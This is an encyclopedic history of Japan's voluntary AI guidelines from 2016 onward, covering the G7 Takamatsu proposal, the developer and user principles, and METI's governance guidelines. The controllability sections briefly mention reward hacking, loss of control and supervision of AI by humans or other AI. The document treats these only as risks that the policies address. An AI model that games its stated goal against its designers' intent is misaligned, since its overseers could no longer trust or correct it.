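# Japan's voluntary AI guidelines, 2016 to 2024

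## Background and the G7 proposal of April 2016

Japan's voluntary AI guidelines are documents in which two ministries set out what the government expects of people who develop, provide or use artificial intelligence. The series began in April 2016, when Japan proposed eight principles for AI developers to the other G7 countries. Guidelines for developers followed in 2017, guidelines for users and service providers in 2019, and guidelines for company management in 2021, with a second version in January 2022. In April 2024 the ministries merged these guidelines into one text for business.

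The guidelines in this series are all soft law, meaning rules that a government publishes and expects people to follow, but that carry no legal penalty. A company that ignores them may still lose trust or business. Hard law consists of statutes and regulations that an agency or a court can enforce.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications, began the series of guidelines. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which is responsible for industrial policy, joined in 2021 with the management guidelines.

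### Why the telecommunications ministry went first

MIC's work on AI grew out of its work on networks. In February 2015 it convened a study group on the future of information and communications technology (ICT), chaired by Jun Murai of Keio University. The group's June 2015 report listed five urgent tasks, beginning with principles for research and development. In February 2016 MIC convened a second group, the Study Group on AI Networking (ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議), under Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo. Its 36 members included AI researchers, lawyers, economists and philosophers, according to a briefing by MIC's Institute for Information and Communications Policy (総務省情報通信政策研究所), *ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議について* (2016) ("On the Study Group on AI Networking").

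There was also an international reason. *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a presentation by an MIC official, called for international discussion because services that use AI can reach people in other countries over a network. Japan had an opportunity to raise the subject in 2016, when it held the G7 presidency and MIC's minister, Sanae Takaichi, was due to chair the group's first meeting of ICT ministers in two decades. The study group first met on 2 February and published an interim report about ten weeks later, on 15 April, two weeks before the ministers arrived.

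### AI networking and its four stages

In that interim report, *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016; roughly, "The Wisdom Network Society that AI networking opens up"), the study group defined AI networking as building and upgrading communications networks that have AI as a component. This meant connecting AI systems to the internet, to each other and to other systems. The definition covered almost all AI, because the group reasoned that most systems then offline could go online and that many would.

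The group expected the change to come in four stages, and it tied particular risks to each.

| Stage | What the study group expected | Risks that first appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single connected systems | An AI works alone, usually over the internet, and helps people, for example by searching case law or screening insurance applications | Hacking, accidents, crime, loss of privacy, harm to consumers, opacity |
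| 2. Systems that cooperate | AIs exchange data and adjust to each other automatically; cars and roadside sensors pass on the state of the road to the cars behind | Unintended events when many different AIs share a network |
| 3. Systems that extend human bodies and brains | Virtual reality, robotics and links between brain and machine raise people's abilities | Manipulation of people's minds, and with it threats to dignity and autonomy |
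| 4. Coexistence with people | AI surrounds people in daily life, as an assistant, an adviser or even a friend | Loss of control, interference with democracy |

The group warned that the stages in its forecast overlap and that its timing of the risks was provisional.

### The Wisdom Network Society and its risks

The study group's goal for the fourth stage was a "Wisdom Network Society" (*chiren shakai*), which would succeed two older goals of Japanese policy, the "network society" of the IT law of 2000 and the "knowledge society" of later government strategies. The group based its argument on a distinction between intelligence and wisdom. It defined intelligence as the function of analysing data, information and knowledge to produce more of them, which machines can perform, and wisdom as the human ability to use that intelligence to deal with things. AI networks would let people connect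 their wisdom and work together across distances. Hamada (2017), in *AI Networking & Wisdom Network Society*, described this society in English as "a human-centered society in which humans live with Networked AI Systems symbiotically".

A goal this general is hard to test, but the group attached eight basic ideals to it. Some of these went almost directly into the later principles, including human dignity and individual autonomy, and the demand that technology and institutions together keep AI networks controllable and transparent.

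The group also included an estimate by the Mitsubishi Research Institute that AI networking would add 121 trillion yen to Japan's annual output in 2045, within a range of 44 to 188 trillion. The institute interviewed at least five specialists for each sector and put their answers into a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. The estimated gain in GDP, which excludes what firms spend on materials and outside services, was 68 trillion yen, but newspapers reported the larger output figure.

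The interim report also identified ten kinds of risk. Four concern systems that do not work as they should: security, network faults, opacity and loss of control. The other six concern harm to rights and legal interests: accidents, crime, consumer harm, privacy, human dignity and autonomy, and democratic government. MIC's Institute for Information and Communications Policy gave short definitions in its official summary of the report, *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016). Opacity means that people cannot properly control a system, or can do so only with difficulty, because its algorithms are too hard to see into. Loss of control covers both a system that runs wild and the arrival of superintelligence, an AI whose abilities exceed those of humans.

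The 2015 group mostly doubted that AI would match humans in all areas by 2045, though it thought AI beyond human level possible in the longer run. The 2016 study group classed accidents with self-driving cars as a predictable risk and loss of control as an "uncertain" one, meaning that nobody can estimate its probability and scale in advance. For uncertain risks, it recommended working through several scenarios and revising them as knowledge grows. It also discussed the precautionary principle, under which a government acts before the science is settled if the damage could be grave or irreversible, and noted the objection that preventing one risk can create another.

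The same discussion contains the closest thing to a reason for soft law that the group gave in 2016. Citing scholars of administrative law, the group argued that officials cannot easily know uncertain risks beforehand, so regulation alone has limits and must be supplemented by softer methods such as self-regulation and providing information. It did not conclude that soft law would be enough, and it listed the division of work between hard and soft law as a question for further study.

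### The eight principles

At Takamatsu, a city in Kagawa Prefecture, Takaichi gave the other delegations a single sheet, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It contained eight principles for the research and development of "AI to be networked":

1. **Transparency:** people can explain and verify how the AI network system behaves.
2. **User assistance:** the system helps users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose.
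3. **Controllability:** "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans".
4. **Security:** the system is robust and dependable.
5. **Safety:** the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
6. **Privacy:** the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties.
7. **Ethics:** research and development respects human dignity and the autonomy of individuals.
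8. **Accountability:** researchers and developers answer to users and other stakeholders.

The demands differ in strength. MIC used the word "ensuring" for transparency, controllability and security, but only "giving consideration" for user assistance, safety and privacy. Read literally, this meant developers had to do more to keep a system under control than to keep it from injuring someone, which MIC almost certainly did not intend.

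The ministers' sheet condenses half a page of the interim report into a line on controllability and omits the specific proposals. In the report, the study group had proposed that developers assess what happens when users modify an AI, when an AI modifies itself, or when many kinds of AI interact on one network. It had also listed ways to limit what a system can do, such as restricting its network access or building in an emergency stop, and ways to shape a system's aims, such as setting its goals and its reward function (the score that a learning system is designed to increase). It cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for both sets of methods. Nearly all of these proposals were topics for developers and researchers to examine.

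### The OECD model

The handout also pointed to the privacy and security guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy market economies, as the kind of document Japan had in mind. These guidelines consist of short principles with explanations. An OECD expert group began work on the privacy guidelines in 1978, and the organisation's council adopted them in September 1980 as a recommendation, which is not legally binding on member states. Experts first met to work on the security guidelines in January 1991, and the guidelines were adopted in November 1992. Both texts were later revised.

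This model suited MIC because the procedure was familiar and could be quick, it produced a text that many governments shared, and it let each country decide how to apply the principles at home. There was also a precedent for having eight principles. The privacy guidelines have eight core principles, and Fumio Shimpo, a member of the study group, had modeled eight principles of robot law on them in October 2015. The study group repeatedly cited Shimpo's list when it explained its own.

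### Rules or guidelines?

Press reports before the meeting made the plan sound stricter. The Japan Times wrote on 15 April of "basic rules" for AI research. A day later, a report from Tokyo in The Nation Thailand, *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), said the government was seeking "rules with which AI developers will have to comply".

MIC's own texts do not support this. Its handout proposed a framework for developers to take into account, and the study group had written of a framework for international reference. Neither text provides for a penalty, a supervisor or a duty to report. But the handout does not contain the word "non-binding", which left journalists some room for the stricter reading. Press coverage also made details stricter. According to The Nation Thailand, it "must be possible" to stop an AI that gets out of control, whereas the study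 group had named emergency stops as one example of a method to examine. Yet the same article reported that the Japanese government expected the ministers only to confirm that as many countries as possible should go on discussing the issue.

### What the ministers agreed

MIC's study group stated in its final report of 20 June 2016, *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* ("Impacts and risks of AI networking"), that the other countries had approved Japan's proposal. The secretariat of the next panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society (ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議), repeated the claim later that year in *検討の背景及び今後の検討事項* ("Background and topics for future study"). The claim can be checked against three records from the meeting itself.

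AI appears once in the ministers' joint declaration (G7, 2016), in a list with the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and robotics. The ministers reaffirmed their commitment to encouraging research on such technologies and planned to take account of the wider social and economic implications in their policies "while remaining technology neutral". In a separate passage they welcomed initiatives to assess the social and economic impact of ICT, which is the closest they came to Takaichi's proposal. The declaration contains no principles for AI developers and no plan to write any.

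The transcript of the closing press conference, MIC's *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), shows that Takaichi listed guidelines for AI research among the things that Japan itself would do. Takaichi also said that the G7 should lead work on development principles with the OECD and other organisations, but offered this as a personal impression from the chair. None of the seven other heads of delegation mentioned AI in their opening remarks. When the broadcaster NHK asked what Japan would do next, Takaichi said that Japan, Germany and the OECD would lead in assessing the effects of AI, and that development guidelines were under discussion. The only other minister to speak about AI was Edward Vaizey of Britain, and only because a reporter from Kyodo News asked about the eight principles. Vaizey praised Japan's "very sensible approach" and said that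 Britain would like to work with Japan on "refining these principles". He supported the draft but evidently considered it unfinished.

MIC's own announcement of the same day, *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology* (2016), begins most items with the words "The G-7 ICT ministers agreed". These include cooperation on the Internet of Things, opposition to unjustified data localisation, and the aim of bringing 1.5 billion more people online by 2020. The item on AI instead begins with "Japan proposed" and describes a joint analysis of the effects of AI networking, "to lead to a discussion of the development principle of AI".

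The later claim is defensible only in a narrow sense. Takaichi had asked for an international discussion, and the other delegations may well have agreed to this at the meeting; the three records contain no sign that anyone objected. In writing, the G7 agreed to encourage AI research, to take its social and economic effects into account and to welcome studies of the impact of ICT in general. It did not adopt the eight principles or commit to drafting guidelines.

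Japan continued without such a commitment. Cabinet decisions of 20 May and 2 June 2016 called for AI development principles, such as transparency and controllability, that countries could refer to internationally. Japan made its case again at an OECD ministerial meeting in June. In October, MIC convened the Conference toward AI Network Society to draft a full set of guidelines. The text that the conference published in July 2017 had nine principles, up from eight, according to MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017).

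## Writing the 2017 guidelines for AI developers

The Conference toward AI Network Society first met on 31 October 2016. Its chair, Osamu Sudo, had also led the earlier study group. By June 2017 its members included senior figures from Hitachi, Fujitsu, NEC, NTT Data, Microsoft Japan and Google, as well as professors of law, economics and engineering, so industry took part in the drafting. A subcommittee under Susumu Hirano of Chuo University did most of the work on the guidelines.

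On 15 December 2016 the conference's secretariat, which MIC staffed, gave the members an issues paper (論点整理). Nearly all of its proposals are phrased as questions, so they committed nobody to them. The proposals went much further than the text the conference published seven months later.

### Testing AI for loss of control

The boldest proposals concerned controllability. Developers would check in advance that an AI was formally consistent (verification) and fit for its purpose in practice (validation). The secretariat wanted them to look especially for reward hacking, in which an AI achieves its goal as literally stated but defeats the designer's intention. They would also look for faults that appear when users modify an AI, use it in unplanned ways, or run it on a network with many other AIs.

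The secretariat proposed further steps for AI when loss of control was likely or its likelihood was uncertain. Developers would first test the system in a closed laboratory, with no connection to outside networks, and assess the risk before the public used it. They would also take precautions for moving it from the laboratory into society, where unexpected things happen. Including uncertain cases made the proposal broad, because the 2016 study group had classed loss of control in general as an uncertain risk. The secretariat did not suggest who should decide whether a particular AI needed the test.

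Once an AI was in use, people or "another trustworthy AI" would supervise it, and they would need effective ways to stop, disconnect or repair it. Two engineers on the panel, Koichi Hori and Satoshi Kurihara, thought machines might have to check other machines. Yoichiro Itakura, a lawyer, pointed out that an emergency stop can cause accidents and confusion, and asked for a procedure for stopping a system and handing control to a human. In response, the secretariat proposed guidance on technical standards and procedures for emergency stops. It made no proposal for AI that improves itself or builds other AI, and only asked how people should supervise such systems.

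### Closed laboratories and academic freedom

The guidelines would apply to any developer and to any AI that could connect to a network, but not to research inside a closed laboratory. "Closed" meant that the researchers had taken measures to block influences into and out of the laboratory. The secretariat said that an AI without a link to the outside is less likely to harm anyone beyond the laboratory, and that the guidelines' scope should be as narrow as possible to protect academic freedom.

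The proposed test would take place in a laboratory, where this exemption meant the guidelines did not apply. The secretariat reconciled the two by saying that researchers should prepare while still in the laboratory, so that the AI met the principles by the time they connected it to an outside network or put it to practical use. The guidelines would therefore cover the AI's condition when it left the laboratory, but not the research itself. The conference kept the exemption in 2017 and added secure sandboxes (isolated test environments) as an example of a closed space.

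### Public money, certification and liability

The secretariat planned to follow the OECD's format, in which a council recommendation addresses governments and an annex contains the principles. The annex would not bind developers, but the recommendation would suggest ways to give the principles some force.

One suggestion was for governments to consider setting conditions based on the principles when they buy AI or fund AI research. The secretariat cited an October 2016 White House report, which had asked federal agencies to review the terms of grants that pay for AI used in important decisions about individuals.

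Another suggestion was to give customers a legal reason to prefer certified AI. A developer could volunteer information about an AI to an independent expert body, which would assess the AI against the principles and certify it. Uncertified AI would stay on the market, because the secretariat thought competition between the two was useful. If a certified AI injured a third party, the law could reduce the liability of a user who had relied on the certificate, for example by treating that user as free of fault.

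On its own, this rule would leave some victims with nobody to sue. Takehiro Ohya, a law professor at Keio University, had warned the panel about such a "liability gap". The secretariat therefore added that the service provider or the developer should bear a suitable share of the liability, backed by insurance. In its proposals on the use of AI, it also suggested shifting the burden of proof to providers and developers, who know far more about a system than an injured person does. A certificate would make a developer's product easier to sell, but the developer might have to pay for accidents that customers would otherwise have paid for.

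Ohya also objected that people's choices in a market can harm minorities and human rights. The secretariat accepted the point and proposed that governments consider laws in particular sectors to protect interests that should not be traded off against others.

### Why the secretariat called legislation premature

In the same paper, the secretariat called legislation premature because AI was still in its infancy. It said this only about how AI systems connect and work together, including standards and patents, and about fair access to AI services. Until harm became clearly likely, it said, governments should share the guidelines internationally, watch developments, exchange good practice and work out how to settle disputes.

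This is close to the reverse of the precautionary principle, which the study group had discussed earlier in 2016. The argument is reasonable for technical standards, because a government that sets a standard too early may choose the wrong one, while it can usually make up for a late start. The argument would be much weaker for loss of control, because clear evidence of the danger might come only from an accident. In December the secretariat did not apply the argument to loss of control, but it did not propose a law on it either.

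Caution about legislation was common at the time. A committee of Britain's House of Commons had concluded in September 2016 that comprehensive rules for AI would be premature. In February 2017, however, the European Parliament asked the European Commission for a law on robotics, with a register of smart robots and rules on liability.

### The first consultation

MIC published a revised version of the issues paper on 28 December 2016 and took comments until 31 January 2017. The revision included new remarks from the panel, and these remarks did not divide neatly between business and academia. In MIC's *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017) ("Report on the call for comments on issues for the AI development guidelines"), Hitoshi Mitomo of Waseda University, the vice-chair, worried that stressing risk too much would leave a bad impression. Toshio Iwamoto, the president of NTT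 Data, asked whether society should bar AI that fell below a certain standard from the network once AI had become infrastructure.

Outside the panel, the Japan Association of New Economy, a lobby group for internet and other newer companies, argued that innovation in AI needs a free and open environment. It wrote that third-party certification and disclosure of information by developers "may discourage developers and impede innovations". It also wanted MIC to explain how AI differs from existing information systems, and to deal with privacy when people use AI rather than when developers build it.

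The fear about certification was plausible, even though the scheme was voluntary. A voluntary certificate can become a requirement in practice if public buyers insist on it or if customers lose legal protection without it, and the secretariat had proposed a version of both. But the association's published summary contains no cost estimate and no example of a project that certification would have stopped.

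The conference explained its response to the comments in the draft of its final report, *報告書２０１７（案）* (2017) ("Report 2017 (draft)"). It clarified that the guidelines were non-binding pointers to matters developers should keep in mind, not standards to comply with. Developers would explain to users and others what they had done about these matters. The conference also promised not to hinder particular technologies, such as deep learning, or working methods, such as agile development, in which programmers build and revise software in short cycles. What it expected of a developer could vary with the technology.

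The conference did not attribute these changes to any one respondent, but it clearly moved towards the association's position on certification and the definition of AI. It did not give way on privacy, and in the final principles it still asked developers to assess privacy effects in advance and to build in protection from the design stage.

### The Tokyo forum and the second consultation

Before finishing the draft, MIC held a forum at the University of Tokyo on 13 and 14 March 2017 to test its approach on foreign experts. Officials from the United States, Italy, Germany, France, the EU and the OECD took part. The speakers included Edward Felten, a former White House adviser, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which studies risks from AI. The organisers reported broad agreement that a "non-regulatory and non-binding approach" was appropriate,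 but this was their reading of the discussion, and participants had not voted on a text. An official of the European Parliament also spoke, less than a month after the Parliament had asked for binding rules.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) held its second consultation from 14 June to 7 July 2017, this time on the full draft report with the guidelines attached. It led only to small revisions, mostly added explanations. By then the conference had conceded the main point, that the guidelines would not bind developers. MIC released the final version on 28 July.

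### What counted as AI

In December the secretariat wanted to leave AI undefined because researchers disagreed and the technology was changing. But the 2017 text defines "AI software" as software that changes its own output or program by learning or similar means, and an "AI system" as any system that contains such software, such as a robot or cloud service. The conference chose learning as the test because a system that changes after its release can create risks that its developer could not foresee or easily limit. The test also distinguished AI from ordinary software.

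The definition covers the specialised AI of 2017 and would also cover artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person. Most of the panel wanted to include general AI, arguing that nobody could draw a firm line between it and specialised AI, that experts disagreed about when it would arrive, and that the public's fears about it needed an answer. A minority replied that general AI was a distant prospect with no clear path to it, and that including it could restrict research freedom for no present benefit.

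The majority had the better case for a text of this kind, because a definition based on learning requires no predictions and the guidelines imposed no legal duty that could burden researchers in the meantime. A Cabinet Office panel had taken an approach similar to the minority's, limiting its March 2017 report to AI that already existed or was certain to arrive soon. The disagreement continued in May 2018, when the AI company Preferred Networks submitted *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018) ("Opinion for the Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI") to another government panel. It argued that any debate about AI must specify which systems it concerns, because the substance of the debate differs greatly from one kind of system to another.

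### The nine principles

The final list keeps all eight principles from 2016, in a new order, and adds one on collaboration between systems. The main change is that, for transparency, controllability and security, the conference replaced the study group's verb *kakuho suru* ("ensure") with *ryūi suru* ("pay attention to").

| Principle in 2017 | What the 2016 text asked of developers | What the 2017 text asked of developers |
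|---|---|---|
| 1. Collaboration | (no such principle) | Pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work with each other |
| 2. Transparency | Ensure that people can verify and explain how the system behaves | Pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain the results of its judgments |
| 3. Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Pay attention to the system's controllability |
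| 4. Safety | Give consideration to the life and body of users and third parties | Take care that the system does not harm life, body or property through actuators (parts that move or act on things) or other means |
| 5. Security | Ensure that the system is robust and reliable | Pay attention to the system's security |
| 6. Privacy | Give consideration to the privacy of users and third parties | Take care that the system does not infringe it |
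| 7. Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | The same |
| 8. User assistance | Give consideration to helping users and offering them choices | Take care that the system can do so |
| 9. Accountability | Be accountable to users and other stakeholders | Make efforts to be accountable to them |

The new verbs ended the mismatch between control and physical safety by weakening the stronger demands. The change had no legal effect, since neither version carried a penalty, but it made it more difficult to hold a company to the text. It is far harder for a critic to show that a developer paid no attention to control than to show that it failed to ensure it.

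The new principle, collaboration, was deliberately put first. The secretariat had also considered starting with transparency and controllability. People who cite a list tend to quote its first items, and the secretariat wanted them to quote a benefit along with the risks. The argument against putting collaboration first was that it is not a problem peculiar to AI. In its notes on the principle, the conference asked developers to share information, follow international standards and license essential patents fairly.

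The notes on transparency show how far the conference went to reassure companies. In December the secretariat had proposed that developers ensure that people could check records of inputs, outputs and communications, at least for AI that might endanger life or make important decisions about individuals. It asked only for reasonable efforts to make the AI's judgments transparent, because deep learning is hard to interpret. Panel member Maruyama had argued for "reasonable transparency" so that strict requirements would not hold back development. The conference's summary, *報告書2017（案）概要* (2017) ("Overview of the draft Report 2017"), applies the reasonableness standard to the whole principle. It adds that the conference did not expect developers to disclose algorithms, source code or training data.

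On controllability, developers should try to verify and validate a system beforehand and, as far as the technology allows, pay attention to whether people or a trusted AI can supervise it effectively. The overview does not mention the closed-laboratory test, but it is a short summary, so the omission does not prove that the conference had dropped the idea. The overview lists the plan for AI that monitors other AI, and can stop, disconnect or repair it, as a subject for future research.

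### What remained of the enforcement proposals

The guidelines kept little of the plans to give the principles force. The conference ended them by saying that governments and international organisations should encourage dialogue, developers and users should share good practice, and standards bodies should publish recommended models that fit the guidelines. It also said that governments should support AI developers and their research.

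Under the December proposals on procurement and grants, governments would have set requirements as customers and funders. This list includes them only as hosts and sponsors, and it also omits certification and reduced liability for users. Some weaker, related ideas remained on the conference's agenda for later study: the voluntary supply of information by developers, insurance to protect users, and the division of responsibility after an accident.

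Accountability remained the main pressure on developers. The conference expected them to tell users and others how they had dealt with the principles, and customers could then judge for themselves. This can work where customers understand the explanation and have an alternative. Mitomo had raised doubts about this with the panel, observing that sellers hold most of the information in the AI market. The 2017 text did little to correct that imbalance, because no independent body checked what developers reported.

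### A draft for Turin and Paris

The text's official English title is "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions". The conference had finished its work, but it regarded the result as Japan's contribution to guidelines that other countries would help write. Its report uses "AI Development Guidelines" as the provisional name for that future document. The conference also expected companies, researchers, officials and the public in Japan to continue the discussion and reach a consensus.

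A practical argument for this was that a purely Japanese text would have reached only some of the developers whose systems people in Japan used. But a draft gives companies little reason to act before the final version, and the final version depended on governments that had not made any commitments.

The conference had hopes for two meetings in the autumn of 2017. The G7's ICT and industry ministers met in Turin in September. In the passages of their declaration that Tsuchiya quotes, they recognised that AI could bring "immense benefits" and shared a vision of human-centric AI "which drives innovation and growth in the digital economy". They also wanted all stakeholders to exchange views, and an annex set out a "multistakeholder exchange" on AI. The term "human-centric" matched the Japanese panel's language, but the quoted passages contain no principles for developers and no commitment to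 write any. On this evidence, Japan had gained agreement on a term and another round of talks.

In October MIC and the OECD held a joint conference on AI in Paris. The conference was a chance to present the draft and hear reactions, but it could not adopt guidelines. The OECD was still the more promising route, because its secretariat and member countries had supported work on AI guidelines when Japan raised the subject in November 2016 and May 2017. The OECD council adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019.

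## From developers to users and company management, 2018 to 2022

After the 2017 guidelines, MIC's panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society, turned from developers to users. An AI system that keeps learning in a hospital or a bank depends partly on the data it receives there, so its users also bear some responsibility. The panel's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (July 2018) proposed ten principles for users. The final AI Utilization Guidelines followed in August 2019.

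The conference used the word "user" broadly, to cover companies that provide AI services to others, businesses that use AI in their own work, and consumers. A developer that kept updating a system after selling it also counted as a service provider. Under the final text, users with more control over a system were expected to take more care. A business that did not run its AI itself could take less care than one that did, but it should promptly ask the developer or provider to take any measures needed. A consumer who ran a system might have to take as much care as a developer.

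### The ten principles

The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) lists principles that mainly promote benefits first, then those that mainly reduce risks, and finally those that mainly build trust. In the table, "users" covers service providers, business users and consumers.

| Principle | Who should act | What the 2019 text asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proper utilization | Users | Make efforts to use AI in a proper scope and manner, with a proper division of roles between people and AI |
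| 2. Data quality | Users, data providers | Pay attention to the quality of the data from which AI learns |
| 3. Collaboration | Service providers, business users, data providers | Pay attention to how systems work together (all users should consider that networking can create or amplify risks) |
| 4. Safety | Users | Take care that AI does not harm life, body or property |
| 5. Security | Users, data providers | Pay attention to security |
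| 6. Privacy | Users, data providers | Take care that the use of AI does not infringe anyone's privacy |
| 7. Human dignity and individual autonomy | Users | Respect both |
| 8. Fairness | Service providers, business users, data providers | Pay attention to possible bias, and take care that AI does not unfairly discriminate against individuals or groups |
| 9. Transparency | Service providers, business users | Pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain the AI's judgments |
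| 10. Accountability | Users | Make efforts to be accountable to stakeholders |

Seven of the ten principles carry over from the nine of 2017. Proper utilization, data quality and fairness are new, while controllability and user assistance are no longer separate principles. Dropping controllability was odd, since the user is often the person best placed to stop a system, but parts of it survived under proper utilization. In the 2018 draft, the conference discussed when a person should decide whether to follow an AI's judgment, and suggested weighing the rights at stake, the AI's reliability compared with a human's, the time available and the user's abilities. It also expected users to cooperate with others in stopping and restoring a system after an accident.

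The draft's clearest warning about control comes under collaboration, where the conference wrote that connecting AI systems could cause or amplify risks such as loss of control. Trouble in one system could spread to the whole network, systems could fail to coordinate, and their interactions could become too complicated to analyse. The conference expected users to "pay attention" to such problems, which was a weak safeguard because most users see only their own system.

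### Phases of use and trade-offs

To make the principles more practical, the conference broke them down into 27 points and marked which of seven phases each one applies to. Four phases are for organisations that run AI: building it, implementing it in a larger system, deploying it and operating it. The other three are for people who do not run it: before use, during use and when data is collected from use. Five points, including checking that training data is representative, apply in every phase.

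A service provider could use the table as a work plan. While building an AI, the provider would remove bias from the training data and record where the data came from. When implementing the AI, the provider would add a fail-safe, a mechanism that keeps the whole system safe if the AI fails. While operating the AI, the provider would inspect, repair and update it, and log its inputs and outputs.

The conference admitted that some of these tasks conflict:

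- Protecting privacy can reduce accuracy, because it keeps informative data out of the system.
- Removing bias can reduce accuracy by distorting the data.
- Making a model explainable can reduce accuracy, raise costs and expose private or security-sensitive information.
- Collecting enough data to represent everyone fairly increases the risk to privacy and security.
- Keeping more logs costs more and leaves more to steal or leak.

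These are tendencies, and some can reverse. For example, if a bank's training data leaves out a group of customers, adding them may make its system both fairer and more accurate. Where the principles do conflict, the conference asked only for an "appropriate balance" between benefits and risks. It did not rank the principles, so each company could decide how much privacy or explainability to give up for accuracy.

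### The Social Principles and the OECD

Officially, the guidelines rank below the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the government adopted on 29 March 2019. The seven Social Principles are human-centricity; education and literacy; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation. They address society as a whole, especially legislators and officials, and call on companies to write and follow their own AI principles. MIC's conference offered its guidelines as practical help with that task. The ten principles in the guidelines predate the Social Principles and changed little in wording between the 2018 draft and the final text.

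Both ministries linked Japan's work to the OECD Recommendation on AI, which the organisation's 36 members and six partner countries adopted on 22 May 2019. METI's Expert Group on How AI Principles Should be Implemented wrote in *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2022) that the Social Principles "contributed to the formulation" of the OECD text. The finished principles are unlikely to have had a large effect, because Japan adopted them less than eight weeks before the OECD acted, and the OECD's experts had been meeting since September 2018. Earlier drafts may have mattered more. The Conference toward AI Network Society made a more modest claim in *Report 2022* (2022), that active discussions at the G7 and the OECD accompanied the Takamatsu meeting of 2016.

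Japan clearly helped to put AI principles on the OECD's agenda, but the evidence that it shaped their wording is weak and comes from Japan's own ministries. It had raised AI guidelines at the OECD in 2016 and 2017, and it and Canada led the discussion of accountability at a G7 conference in December 2018. Accountability became one of the OECD's five principles, but it also appears in lists that the European Commission's expert group and the engineering association IEEE published in spring 2019, so its inclusion is little evidence of Japanese influence.

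Japan hosted the meeting of trade and digital ministers on 8 and 9 June 2019 at which the G20 first adopted AI principles. The ministers took these principles from the OECD Recommendation, so Japan's contribution was to help bring an existing text to countries outside the OECD, such as China, India and Russia.

### METI's six steps

By 2019 Japanese companies had AI principles for developers, for users and for society, but little help in applying them. *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021) reports that members of an industry group tried to write AI principles into their in-house rules and concluded that they needed practical guidance to connect the two. The expert group behind the report, chaired by Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo, included people from NTT Data, Microsoft Japan and Panasonic, as well as law professors and representatives of consumer organisations. The expert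 group observed that guidance organised by principle, such as MIC's, is hard to translate into corporate governance.

METI therefore organised its AI Governance Guidelines by management task. Version 1.0 came out on 9 July 2021. It contains 21 "action targets", steps for companies that develop or operate AI systems, with a few for companies that supply data. The targets follow six stages:

1. **Analyse conditions and risks.** The company studies the benefits and harms its AI could cause, including past incidents with similar systems. It finds out what the public accepts and assesses its own experience with AI.
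2. **Set goals.** Top management considers whether to write an AI policy. It may adopt the Social Principles instead.
3. **Build a management system.** The company compares each AI system with its goals, trains staff, shares information with business partners and prepares for incidents.
4. **Operate it.** The company keeps records, monitors its AI systems and considers publishing what it does.
5. **Evaluate it.** People who neither designed nor run the management system check whether it works. The company also considers asking outsiders for their opinions.
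6. **Analyse again.** The company returns to the first stage "in a timely manner".

METI calls this cycle agile governance, on the view that AI and public attitudes towards it change too quickly for a company to set its goals and procedures only once. The cycle has two loops. In one, the company redesigns its management system if the evaluation shows that it is not meeting its goals. In the other, it reconsiders the goals if the risks or public expectations have changed.

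A company can follow this method without waiting for a new law. METI called for "timely" repetition of the analysis but set no timetable, so a less diligent company could wait until after an accident. One of the hypothetical companies in METI's examples reports to management regularly, even when nothing has gone wrong, but tries to avoid "governance fatigue" from haphazard reviews.

### Gap analysis

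The central task is the gap analysis in action target 3-1. The company first compares an AI system with its goals and identifies any gap. It then works out what harm the gap could cause and judges whether that harm is acceptable, given its severity, scope and frequency. If not, the company reconsiders how to develop or operate the system. The process should include people not directly involved in developing or operating AI systems.

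An appendix supplies sample questions for the analysis. These include whether the developer chose a measure of fairness and tested the system against it, whether it told the customer when ordinary software would do the job about as well, and whether the operator can switch to a process without AI if the system goes wrong. Companies may change or ignore these questions.

METI's expert group also described how fictional companies might carry out the analysis. At a small firm, the chief technical officer reviews every project with the developers and colleagues from outside development. A large firm sends all its projects to an ethics committee. Another developer starts its analyses earlier after it finds a risk near the end of a project and has to pay part of the redesign cost. The last example gives companies a commercial reason to look for problems early, at least where late changes are expensive.

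The expert group added that it would be wrong to stop development "simply because a gap was found". This is reasonable, since few systems meet every goal perfectly. The greater weakness is that the company itself decides how much harm is acceptable, even when the harm falls on other people, and the outsiders in the process can be colleagues from another department.

### Declining and explaining

At four points a company may decline to do what METI suggests, provided it is ready to explain why.

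| Action target | What the company may decline to do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1-3 | Assess its own proficiency in AI | It judges the possible harm to be minor |
| 2-1 | Set AI governance goals | It judges the possible harm to be minor |
| 4-3 | Publish information about its AI governance | It has considered doing so |
| 5-2 | Ask outsiders for their opinions | It has considered doing so |

The arrangement spares a small company with a harmless product from needless paperwork. But the company only has to be "prepared to explain", so a refusal to comply may stay private unless somebody asks about it. Companies that METI's expert group interviewed had received questions about AI governance from European institutional investors, but consumers are less likely to know whom to ask.

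### What version 1.1 changed

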